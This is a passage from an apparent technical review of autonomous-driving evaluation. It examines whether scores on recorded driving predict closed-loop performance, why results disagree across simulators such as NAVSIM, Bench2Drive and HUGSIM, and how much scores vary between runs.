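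The top scores have nearly stopped improving. *RLFTSim* (2026), which used the realism score itself as a training reward, reached 0.7867, against 0.7861 for TrajTok. The gap is about twice the standard error that *RLFTSim* measured on the validation set. These figures cannot go in the table above because they were calculated assuming a perfect red-light score for every model, which is why TrajTok has two different scores. *RLFTSim* suggests that the plateau may partly reflect weaknesses in the score rather than in the simulated traffic. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open.

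Traffic that scores higher on this realism measure is not always safer. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared SMART with agents trained by driving among copies of themselves, with a little human data to keep their style natural. SMART scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and reached its goals less often. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used hand-written safety rules to choose the movements of a traffic model called CAT-K. Its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

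Montali and colleagues argue that simulated traffic should not be free of collisions, because real traffic includes distracted drivers. But Waymo's recordings contain few crashes, so it is hard to tell from the data how often simulated drivers should cause them. If simulated cars crash more often than people do, they will cause some of the crashes that occur when a planner is tested among them, and the scorer has to assign blame correctly for each one.

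The challenge also leaves out two things that a planner test needs. Road users who come into view after the start do not appear, so no cyclist can emerge from behind a parked van. Entrants also simulate the ego vehicle themselves and upload the finished movements, so the challenge does not test how the traffic responds to an unfamiliar planner, such as one that stops halfway through a left turn. A high score shows that the traffic looks natural around an ego vehicle that drives much like the one in the recording. Montali and colleagues suggest running future entries against planners that the entrants do not control.

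## Whether better scores on recordings mean better driving

Replaying a recording takes far less computation than running a simulator, so developers score most versions of a model on recordings and test only a few by having them drive. This works if versions that score better on recordings also drive better. Several groups have checked by putting the same models through both kinds of test and calculating the correlation between the results. Published correlations are often negative even when the two tests agree, because a good model has a low error and a high driving score. Unless noted, signs here are reversed where needed so that a positive correlation means that models with better scores on recordings tended to drive better.

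### Lower error, worse driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a varied set of camera-based networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. Each network then steered towards a goal in 25 trials per test condition, while the program that had produced the training drives controlled the throttle and brake. Steering error on recordings was only weakly related to driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

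Mean squared error doesn't distinguish errors that cancel from errors that add up. Suppose one network alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right, while another always steers one degree too far left. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the first weaves slightly within its lane and the second drifts off the road.

Codevilla and colleagues found two ways to strengthen the relationship. One was to test on images from cameras turned 30 degrees to either side, which show roughly what a car sees when it has started to veer off. The other was to change the error measure. Their thresholded relative error, for example, counts the share of moments at which

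|predicted angle − true angle| ≥ α × |true angle|

With α = 0.1, a steering error counts only if it exceeds 10% of the required angle, so a one-degree error counts on a straight road but not in a bend that needs 20 degrees of steering. The best measures' correlation with driving was more than 60% stronger than that of mean squared error.

In the same year, Bansal and colleagues compared two versions of ChauffeurNet. One was trained by imitation alone, while the full version was also trained on shifted paths and with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The imitation-only version had the smaller L2 error on 10,000 recorded examples. But when both started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, in 20 variants, the imitation-only version never recovered and the full version always did. Recordings of good driving contain almost no such situations, so the L2 error on them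 could not measure the ability to recover. On examples with artificially shifted paths, the imitation-only version did have a larger error than a version trained on such paths.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used the nuPlan benchmark for a larger comparison in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, running several planners on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's path and heading, and the closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations. All scores range from 0 to 100.

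| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, then learned | 84 | 93 | 92 |

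Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in replayed traffic is −0.89. PDM-Open, which has the best open-loop score, is a small network that receives only the ego vehicle's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users.

PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly why a planner's open-loop score can improve when its driving does not. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, because a new plan soon replaces it. Dauner and colleagues made PDM-Hybrid by keeping the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and using a small network to adjust the rest to look more like human driving. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change the driving, because the car never carried out the adjusted part of the plan.

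Changing one parameter can also move the scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues cut the maximum acceleration in the Intelligent Driver Model from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

Karnchanachari and colleagues reported the same split between learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan. They warned that the Intelligent Driver Model may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic follows a similar formula. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model scored almost as well in replayed traffic, which doesn't follow the formula.

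### Predictors that feed a planner

Testing a prediction model in closed loop means connecting it to a planner, because the model does not drive. The planner may use only part of each forecast, and it has to wait for the forecast to arrive.

Wu, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, connected eight predictors to two planners in SUMMIT, a crowded-traffic simulator built on CARLA. The simpler planner, RVO, uses one forecast per step, while DESPOT explores many possible futures and needs hundreds. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios, with a driving score that averaged measures of keeping at least a metre from other road users, speed and smoothness.

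The versions of ADE included a static one, calculated from recordings made in the simulator beforehand, and a dynamic one, calculated from the drives themselves, in which the other road users reacted to the ego vehicle.

| Error measure | Correlation with driving, RVO | Correlation with driving, DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static ADE | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| Static minADE | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Dynamic ADE | 0.61 | 0.31 |
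| Dynamic ADE, nearest road users only | 0.77 | 0.51 |

With eight predictors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the 0.77 correlation does. The pattern is still plausible, because forecasts matter most for road users close enough to hit, in the situations that the car's own driving creates. But dynamic ADE is less independent of driving quality than it looks, because poor driving may make traffic harder to predict.

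Computing time also mattered. SUMMIT moves in steps of 0.03 seconds. Wu and colleagues gave DESPOT about 0.03, 0.3 or 1 second to plan each step (30, 3 or 1 Hz).

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving at 30 Hz | Driving at 3 Hz | Driving at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
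| LaneGCN, a network that reads the map | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the simple constant-velocity rule beat LaneGCN by 0.116. Allowing thirty times as much computing time shrank the gap to 0.019. Most of LaneGCN's disadvantage therefore came from its slowness, which displacement errors don't measure. Only the 30 Hz column applies to a real car, although faster chips or a planner that needs fewer forecasts would narrow the gap.

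Bouzidi and colleagues used planners with much lower requirements. They trained predictors on four public datasets and tested them with these planners driving in 50 interactive 15-second nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. One planner prepares only for the most probable path of each road user. The other keeps several plans, one for each set of likely paths, and makes them identical at first so that it can choose between them later.

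They also measured consistency by comparing the predicted endpoint at each step with the prediction made one step earlier for the same future moment, and dividing the shift by the road user's speed. Forecasts that keep switching between manoeuvres give a high value.

| Predictor | minADE on recordings | Shift between successive forecasts | Score, one-path planner | Score, several-path planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
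| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 3.18 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 2.61 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 5.46 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 2.82 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23–3.89 m | 1.04–1.08 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The one-path planner drove as well with simple motion rules as with MTR, although the rules' error was several times larger. Perfect forecasts added only 0.05 to the score, so the planner was the limit. AutoBot had the same error as MTR but a much lower score. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to its jumpy forecasts, which made the planner change its plan repeatedly and drive jerkily. AutoBot's forecasts were also the least confident, by their measure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of jumpiness from that of low confidence.

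The several-path planner made better use of learned forecasts. With it, MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, scored highest of the learned predictors. This is good evidence that the larger model was not needed, but it only weakly supports the claim that the smaller one drives better. Each of the 50 scenes counts for 0.02 of the score, so MTR-Mini's lead of 0.032 over MTR amounts to less than two scenes, and the collision rates of 2% and 8% are one collision and four.

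*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) used many more scenes, 9,059 from nuScenes, but held the predictor fixed. It tested whether forecast accuracy in a scene was related to how well a planner drove there. The correlations were −0.34 for MTR, −0.37 for AutoBot and −0.40 for Wayformer, so the car tended to drive better where the forecasts were worse.

The negative correlation does not mean that bad forecasts help. Part of the driving score rewards efficiency, and the correlation with efficiency was also negative, at about −0.3. On a fast open road, forecasts miss by more metres and the car makes good progress, so the correlation could be negative even if the forecasts had no effect on the planner.

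Da and colleagues propose a score that combines the forecast error with the spread of the forecasts. A separate network estimates how critical each scene is, and the score gives spread more weight in critical scenes, where a planner should prepare for several outcomes. The score's correlations with driving performance were 0.22, 0.27 and 0.18, and it was the only measure tested that correlated positively for all three predictors. These correlations are small, and even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between scenes. Spread alone was unreliable, with a correlation of −0.59 for two predictors and 0.61 for AutoBot. Part of the combined score's correlation may also come from the network that estimates how critical a scene is, since the score tends to rise with that estimate whatever the predictor does.

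### Planners that improve on recordings

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the 2018 experiment under harder conditions. They made 82 variants of the planner TransFuser by changing its image network, sensors and training length, and by randomly switching off 10 to 30% of the network's units in some variants. Each variant drove the 36 long CARLA routes of Longest6, controlling the pedals as well as the steering.

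Thresholded relative error, one of the best measures in the earlier study, had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score. Another of Codevilla and colleagues' measures, which only checks whether the model steers left, straight or right, dropped to 0.22. Both measures had worked better for steering in a quiet town than they did for whole drives through traffic. The ordinary displacement error of the final planned point correlated more strongly with the driving score than either of them.

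Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors at moments when the model was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times on the same input with different units switched off and measured how much the outputs varied. The correlation rose to 0.69, 0.08 above the best of the older measures, and to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained models. Both figures call for caution, because the team optimised the weights that combine the errors, and many of the 82 variants were closely related or deliberately damaged. Damaged models are easy to tell from sound ones, so correlations may be lower among planners that someone might deploy.

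The study also used small camera-guided robots. On short tests with traffic lights and crossing toys, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. On longer outdoor routes, the plain average error tracked the driving score slightly better.

A company that retrains its planner on new recordings needs to know whether the update is better than the model already in its cars. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) simulated this retraining with nuPlan data. It updated two existing planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of scenarios, one group after another. Four training methods and three variations of the sequence gave 12 updated versions of each planner.

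PlanTF's displacement error improved in six of the 12 versions, but every closed-loop score fell in all 12. In one version, the average error dropped from 3.56 to 3.03 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. The error was lower in six versions under each of two ways of calculating it, and in seven under at least one. A company that released any of those seven because of its lower error would have released a planner that drove worse. For three of the seven, the drop in closed-loop score was larger than the uncertainty of the test, which had only 56 scenarios. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight final versions that Li, Mao and colleagues tested, four for each planner, scored below the originals.

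Yet the two kinds of test ranked PlanTF's versions in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.77. Both results can be true. For example, three updates to a model could change its error by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 m and lower its closed-loop score by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. Both tests would rank the updates in the same order, but the update that reduced the error would still have a worse closed-loop score than the model it replaced.

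The ranking was less useful for Diffusion Planner. The correlation was 0.78 across all 12 versions but 0.29 without four whose driving had collapsed. Li, Mao and colleagues therefore recommend using recordings to catch collapses and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release a version. They had trained the original PlanTF themselves rather than taking it from a car on the road.

### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

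NAVSIM's PDM Score rates plans against driving rules, so it might predict driving performance better than displacement error does. In May 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners that had both a PDM Score and a Bench2Drive driving score.

| Planner | PDM Score | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
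| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the differences d between the two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 0.90

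With only eight planners, the correlation is uncertain. A standard approximation converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 1.50 here, with a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3)) = 0.46. The 95% interval for z is 0.60 to 2.40, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.53 and 0.98, though the approximation is rough for so small a sample. The relationship is very likely real, but its strength could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

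The correlation also depends heavily on the weaker planners. Among the five planners with the highest PDM Scores, it is only 0.60. The same model's driving score on Bench2Drive can vary by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. Chance alone could therefore reverse the ranking of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which are 2.3 points apart.

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score across seven planners. Lower error is better, so perfect agreement would be −1. The ranks in their own table give an even weaker correlation of −0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.82 to 0.70. Seven planners are too few to show that L2 error is useless. One of them, TCP, has both the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without it, the rank correlation becomes 0.37, so lower error goes with worse driving among the other six.

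The PDM Score looks better than L2 (0.90 against 0.14), but the intervals overlap. The two comparisons share only three planners, and the L2 comparison uses CARLA's rules, which include a penalty for slow driving in the score.

The parts of the PDM Score differed in how well they predicted driving. Progress had a correlation of 0.83, staying on the road 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and avoiding at-fault collisions only 0.45. Nearly all the planners avoid collisions in about 98 to 99% of NAVSIM scenes, so this part does little to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying three parts (collisions, staying on the road and progress) gave the same correlation as the full formula, 0.90.

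SafeDrive scores best on collisions, road departures and time to collision, but it drops from third to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say incurs penalties for driving too slowly. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive scores 84.3 for progress on NAVSIM, higher than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both overtake it. The Bench2Drive rules used for the table also exclude slow driving from the driving score, although a very slow car can still run out of time. SafeDrive may instead handle CARLA's staged encounters badly.

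### Waymo's scaling study

The strongest evidence that better scores on recordings lead to better driving comes from Waymo. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 versions of a transformer network, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The network predicts the movements of up to eight road users, including the ego vehicle, as a sequence of small steps chosen from a fixed list.

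As training computation increased, the training loss and two displacement errors, minADE and a version weighted by probability, fell along smooth curves. To test driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models further to plan along a given route, then ran them in 30-second simulations that mixed replayed and learned traffic. Ten times a second, the model proposed 128 plans, and the car carried out the first 0.1 seconds of the selected plan.

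Two models can be equally accurate even if one drives more cautiously than the other, so the researchers adjusted the selection rule for each model. The rule favors a plan close to the other 127 but gives a bonus for progress. They adjusted the size of the bonus, aiming for every model to have the same ratio of scenarios in which it made much more progress than the human driver to scenarios in which it made much less.

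A scenario counts as failed if the car collides, or if it makes far more or far less progress than the human did. The number of failures η fell with the training computation C roughly as

η(C) = aCᵇ + K

where b is negative and K is a floor that more computation would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can serve as a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

Two of the three kinds of failure measure distance from what the human did, as do the errors on recordings. A model that imitates better will therefore tend to fail less often by this definition, even if it collides just as often. The count pools all three kinds, so readers can't tell from it alone how fast collisions fell. Waymo owns the training recordings and test scenarios, so outsiders can't break the count down or add a rival model.

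### How both findings can hold

Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training goal together, while theirs changed only the scale. To see why this matters, suppose two designs each come in three sizes. Design A imitates recordings closely but can't recover from mistakes. Design B has trained on recovery, which makes its plans slightly less like the human driver's.

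| Model | Error on recordings | Failures per 100 drives |
|---|---|---|
| A, small | 0.6 m | 30 |
| A, medium | 0.5 m | 26 |
| A, large | 0.4 m | 22 |
| B, small | 0.9 m | 14 |
| B, medium | 0.8 m | 11 |
| B, large | 0.7 m | 8 |

Within each design, lower error always means fewer failures, and the correlation between error and failures is 1. Across all six models it is −0.54, because the designs differ in a skill that the recordings do not test. ChauffeurNet's two versions also differed in such a skill, whereas Waymo's models are like the three sizes of a single design.

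Evidence from perception fits the same explanation. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports tests of 16 object detectors, each run on the Longest6 routes with the same planner and controller. Little except detection quality could therefore change the driving score, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the nuScenes detection score, a measure calculated without any driving.

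Even among models with the same architecture, lower error does not always mean better driving. The updated versions of PlanTF shared a network but differed in the mix and order of their training scenes. All four versions that learned the groups of scenes in reverse order had a lower error than the original, but only two of the eight trained in forward order did. TransFuser's 82 variants also came from one design, and no error measure predicted their driving perfectly. The smaller MTR drove as well as the larger one, perhaps because a gain of 4 cm is too small to matter to a planner or to detect in 50 scenes. Waymo varied the computation more than a hundredfold, which makes a trend much easier to find.

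Waymo's network may also suit this kind of transfer because it picks each movement from a fixed list and trains on the logarithmic loss. Both choices bring it closer to the conditions under which Foster and colleagues proved that imitation errors grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the fixed list limits compounding errors by hiding small inaccuracies from the model. A planner that outputs exact positions might not improve so smoothly.

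A developer who enlarges a fixed design, trained on the same kinds of scenes, can therefore reasonably use recordings to choose between sizes. Planners from two different papers usually differ in network, training method, controller and computing time, and any of these differences can make the planner that scores better on recordings drive worse. Even Waymo's developers needed closed-loop simulations as well as recordings, to set the progress bonus for each model.

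## Why results from different simulators do not agree

Closed-loop simulation does not establish which model drives best either, because a model that drives well in one simulator often drives badly in another, and the ranking of two models can reverse.

### One manoeuvre in three simulators

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a single manoeuvre, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. It used 269 turns from three simulators that render camera images from recordings of real drives: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey, a newer simulator with 100 routes through the four nuPlan cities. The human driver made the turn in every recording. A model fails if it causes a collision, leaves the road, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. This rule is lenient because it does not count crossing a lane marking or running a red light as a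 failure.

They ran six published models, including WA-JEPA, which plans using a predicted future scene, and garage, a relative of TransFuser. They built a seventh by retraining part of openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system. The table gives the share of turns each model passed. Bold marks the simulator on which a model's developers trained it or reported its scores.

| Model | NAVSIM score, version 1 | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
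|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | none | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | **54%** |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | **68%** |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | **66%** | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | **54%** | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.5 | **76%** | 56% | 47% |
| Human drive, replayed | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six published models passed 36% of the turns on average. The four with a NAVSIM score succeeded on 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's turns, even though its rule is stricter and also fails any plan that runs a red light. NAVSIM's turns are easier, partly because in about half of them the car is already turning and the model only has to continue the turn.

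The ranking also depends on the simulator. UniAD ranks second of the seven models on HUGSIM and last on the other two simulators. Each of the five models with a bold figure passed its largest share of turns on the simulator where its figure is bold. On average, these models passed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. For garage, the difference is within the statistical uncertainty.

Memorised scenes explain little of this home advantage. DrivoR and WA-JEPA had not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, and at least 46 of the 57 AlpaSim turns came from recordings Nvidia had excluded from Alpamayo's training. Developers may still have kept whichever version of a model scored best on their chosen simulator.

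Unfamiliar inputs probably also contribute to the disagreement. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) added a standing pedestrian to real camera images, at a point the car would reach in two seconds. On scenes from the Nvidia dataset it had trained on, Alpamayo 1.5's safety score was 36 points higher when it could see the pedestrian than when it could not. The gain was 18 points on NAVSIM scenes, where the model had fewer cameras and differently spaced frames. The scenes and scoring also differed, so the inputs may not account for the whole gap.

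WA-JEPA tends to follow the road it sees rather than its navigation command, a fault that shows up on Odyssey but is mostly hidden on NAVSIM. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. Following the road is usually enough on NAVSIM, where its plans still followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 cases when the command was set to "straight". On Odyssey, it took the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one way to continue, but at 65% of those with more than one.

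Some skill carries over between simulators. Gao and colleagues retrained openpilot's model on driving logs and then in AlpaSim, where it learned from corrections to its own driving mistakes. Its pass rate rose from 19% to 76% in AlpaSim, from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM.

Their model's lead on Odyssey is less clear than it looks in the table, because it comes mostly from turns that other models never reached. On the 46 turns that all seven models reached, their model came fifth with 47%, though none of the differences was statistically clear.

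### A few degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues drove every HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. They shifted the car sideways by half a metre, rotated it by 3 degrees, changed its speed by 1 m/s or started it further back. Depending on the model, the car passed 23 to 41% of the turns from some starts and failed them from others. For AutoVLA, the share was 69%. Passing and failing drives looked alike ten metres before the junction and separated inside it, where the failing car's heading drifted.

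To test whether heading was the cause, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to turns it normally passed. The garage model then failed 3 of 17 turns, their own model 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The first two failed only after rotations towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA only after rotations towards the outside. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

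They also tried the reverse on 71 turns that models had failed. Before each plan reached the controller, they rotated it by the car's heading error relative to the human's path, typically one or two degrees. This fixed 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed three.

Small differences between simulators can determine whether a model passes a turn. NAVSIM doesn't detect this weakness because it never puts the model in a position that the model's own steering produced.

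### Routes, controllers and inserted cars

Simulators also differ in the route information they give the model. AlpaSim and Odyssey supply a path to follow, while HUGSIM gives only a command such as "turn left". Training garage without route points lowered its pass rate on turns by 7 percentage points on AlpaSim, 19 on Odyssey and 29 on HUGSIM.

The camera views can also differ from those in training. Where a simulator lacked some of a model's cameras, Gao and colleagues built the missing views from the available ones. On Odyssey, this left up to 62% of a rear view black for UniAD, which may have contributed to its 9% result.

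The controller can change the result even if the plan stays the same. Odyssey's controller follows the first second of a plan, while AlpaSim's follows the part between one and two seconds ahead. Gao and colleagues reran 12 Odyssey turns that their model had passed, using a controller like AlpaSim's. The model failed six of them because the car now cut corners. With the same controller, it passed 4 of 14 turns that it had previously failed by running wide.

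The rules for ending a run also favor different driving behavior on different simulators. A collision ends a run on HUGSIM but not on Odyssey, where a model can hit something and still earn credit for finishing the route. On AlpaSim, replayed cars often hit cautious models from behind.

HUGSIM inserts extra cars into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers at the ego vehicle. The recorded human drive scores 0.88 in scenarios without inserted cars and 0.15 in those with them. Its average over all scenarios is about 0.29, slightly less than the 0.31 that Gao and colleagues measured for UniAD. This does not mean that UniAD drives better than a person, because the recorded drive cannot react to the inserted cars.

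HUGSIM's score mostly measures how a model responds to these cars, and how well the model turns has little effect on it. For the three models Gao and colleagues examined, failed turns accounted for 8 to 12% of the lost score. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%.

### Different versions of one benchmark

Two papers can use the same benchmark name for different tests. The table compares driving scores under CARLA's rules, which penalise slow driving, Bench2Drive's rules, which do not, and a patched version of Bench2Drive. The first two columns come mostly from Wang and colleagues. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supplies the third column and the official score for PlanT 2.0.

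| Planner | CARLA's rules | Bench2Drive's rules | Patched Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | not tested |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 45.74 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 44.25 |
| HiP-AD | not listed | 86.77 | 73.46 |
| PlanT 2.0 | not listed | 92.40 | 84.61 |

VAD scores higher than UniAD under CARLA's rules but lower under Bench2Drive's. A paper that took one model's score from each column could report UniAD ahead by up to 6.4 points or VAD ahead by up to 4.6.

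Chen and colleagues patched Bench2Drive because some failures were not caused by the planner. Cars could vanish from the scene, cyclists could behave abnormally, and one town had an invisible stop sign. The patched version also ends each route at the first collision. Suppose a car hits a vehicle 40% of the way along its route but still finishes. The official score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.60 for the collision, giving 100 × 0.60 = 60. If the collision ends the route, the score is 40 × 0.60 = 24.

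The patches lowered PlanT 2.0's score by almost eight points but did not change UniAD's, perhaps because a weak planner often completes too little of the route for the patches to lower its score much. HiP-AD scored 13 points below its published result, though differences in setup may also have contributed.

Scores from different versions of HUGSIM differ even more. *Look* found UniAD scores between 25.7 and 34.5 in papers that used different versions of the simulator or different scenarios. The table gives scores out of 100 for three models on three sets of scenarios.

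| Scenarios | Reported by | UniAD | Latent TransFuser | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 436 | Look, from published results | 32.1 | 26.3 | 16.1 |
| 345 | Rowe and colleagues | 32.7 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| 88, all from nuScenes | Xiong and colleagues | 22.4 | 36.0 | 23.9 |

UniAD leads in the first two rows, the second of which comes from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), but comes last in the third. Xiong and colleagues used only nuScenes scenes and also changed the scoring. Their model, TerraTransfer, outputs one action at a time instead of a plan, so they calculated time to collision and comfort from the path the car drove.

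The choice of scenes may explain part of the reversal. On turns in HUGSIM, UniAD passed 17% of starts in nuScenes scenes and more than 60% in scenes from the Waymo and KITTI-360 driving datasets. However, the nuScenes turns are at only two locations.

### How much a score varies between runs

The same model can also get different scores on the same version of a benchmark. According to *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), CARLA's simulations cannot be made fully repeatable, so a single run gives only one of a range of possible results.

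Chen and colleagues ran five planners three times each on their patched Bench2Drive. The standard deviation of the driving score was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. For PlanT 2.0 it was 0.74, compared with 1.70 under the official rules. Scores for individual skills vary far more because few routes test each one. For example, UniAD's success rate at giving way was 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

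The number of runs needed to support a claim depends on this spread and on the size of the claimed gap. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the real difference between two planners. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each planner needs about

n ≈ 16 (s/Δ)²

runs, plus one or two more when n is small.

| Real difference in driving score | Runs per planner, s = 1.70 | Runs per planner, s = 0.74 |
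|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 47 | 10 |
| 2 points | 13 | 4 |
| 3 points | 7 | 3 |

These numbers could be too low, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very uncertain. The true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

Chen and colleagues argue that their lower variance justifies a single run per method. One run is enough to show large gaps but not small ones. Their training method raised the score of a SparseDriveV2 planner to 71.10, against 68.40 for the best competing method. For HiP-AD, the scores were 75.79 and 75.27. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.74, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.05, so the half-point lead for HiP-AD could easily be due to chance.

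Repeating the simulation doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Suppose training runs differ with a standard deviation t and simulation runs with a standard deviation e. With m trained models and k simulation runs of each, the average score has a standard error of

√(t²/m + e²/(mk)).

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained each design three times and ran each trained model nine times on CARLA benchmarks. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between trained models of the same design and 1.5 points between runs of the same model, the standard error of a design's mean score would be 0.91 points. Running one trained model 27 times would take as much simulation but give a standard error of 1.53 points. *MOVER* (2026) trained models with several random seeds and ran its method and the control under matching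 simulator conditions on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. Comparing the paired results removes some of the noise they share.

NAVSIM has no simulation noise, so it gives a trained model the same score every time, but scores can still vary between training runs of the same design. *CLOVER* (2026) found that three training runs of its planner differed by less than 0.02 points, while three runs of TransFuser differed by more than a point. Developers therefore have to measure training noise separately for each design.

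HUGSIM should also give the same result every time, but its controller stopped each calculation after 0.05 seconds of real time, so the outcome could change when the computer was busy. After Gao and colleagues removed the limit, repeated runs matched. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of scenes. HUGSIM's 99 turns lie at only 22 places, and the results could distinguish the two models in only 4 of the 21 pairs. Testing at more places would reduce this uncertainty, which more runs would not do.

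*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that rerunning entries on CARLA's public leaderboard gave results that differed from the earlier ones by more than training or simulation noise would explain, for every entry except TransFuser. The cause is unclear because the leaderboard's routes are secret. One possibility is that the leaderboard gives a route zero points, without warning, when the driving software crashes.

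### Baselines that are missing from the tables

According to Look, papers on end-to-end models mostly compare them with other learned planners. In Look's own tests on HUGSIM, nine of 16 hand-written planners beat UniAD's learned planner, the best by 41.8 to 32.0. Six of the nine gains and two of the seven losses were larger than twice their standard error.

The best hand-written planner gained 18.8 points in scenarios with a standing car and 17.8 with an oncoming one. It gained nothing when a car steered at the ego vehicle, because UniAD did not predict the swerve. Tuning on HUGSIM doesn't explain the improvement, because Look had not tuned any of the planners on it. Caution doesn't explain it either, because the gain was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds in the first four seconds.

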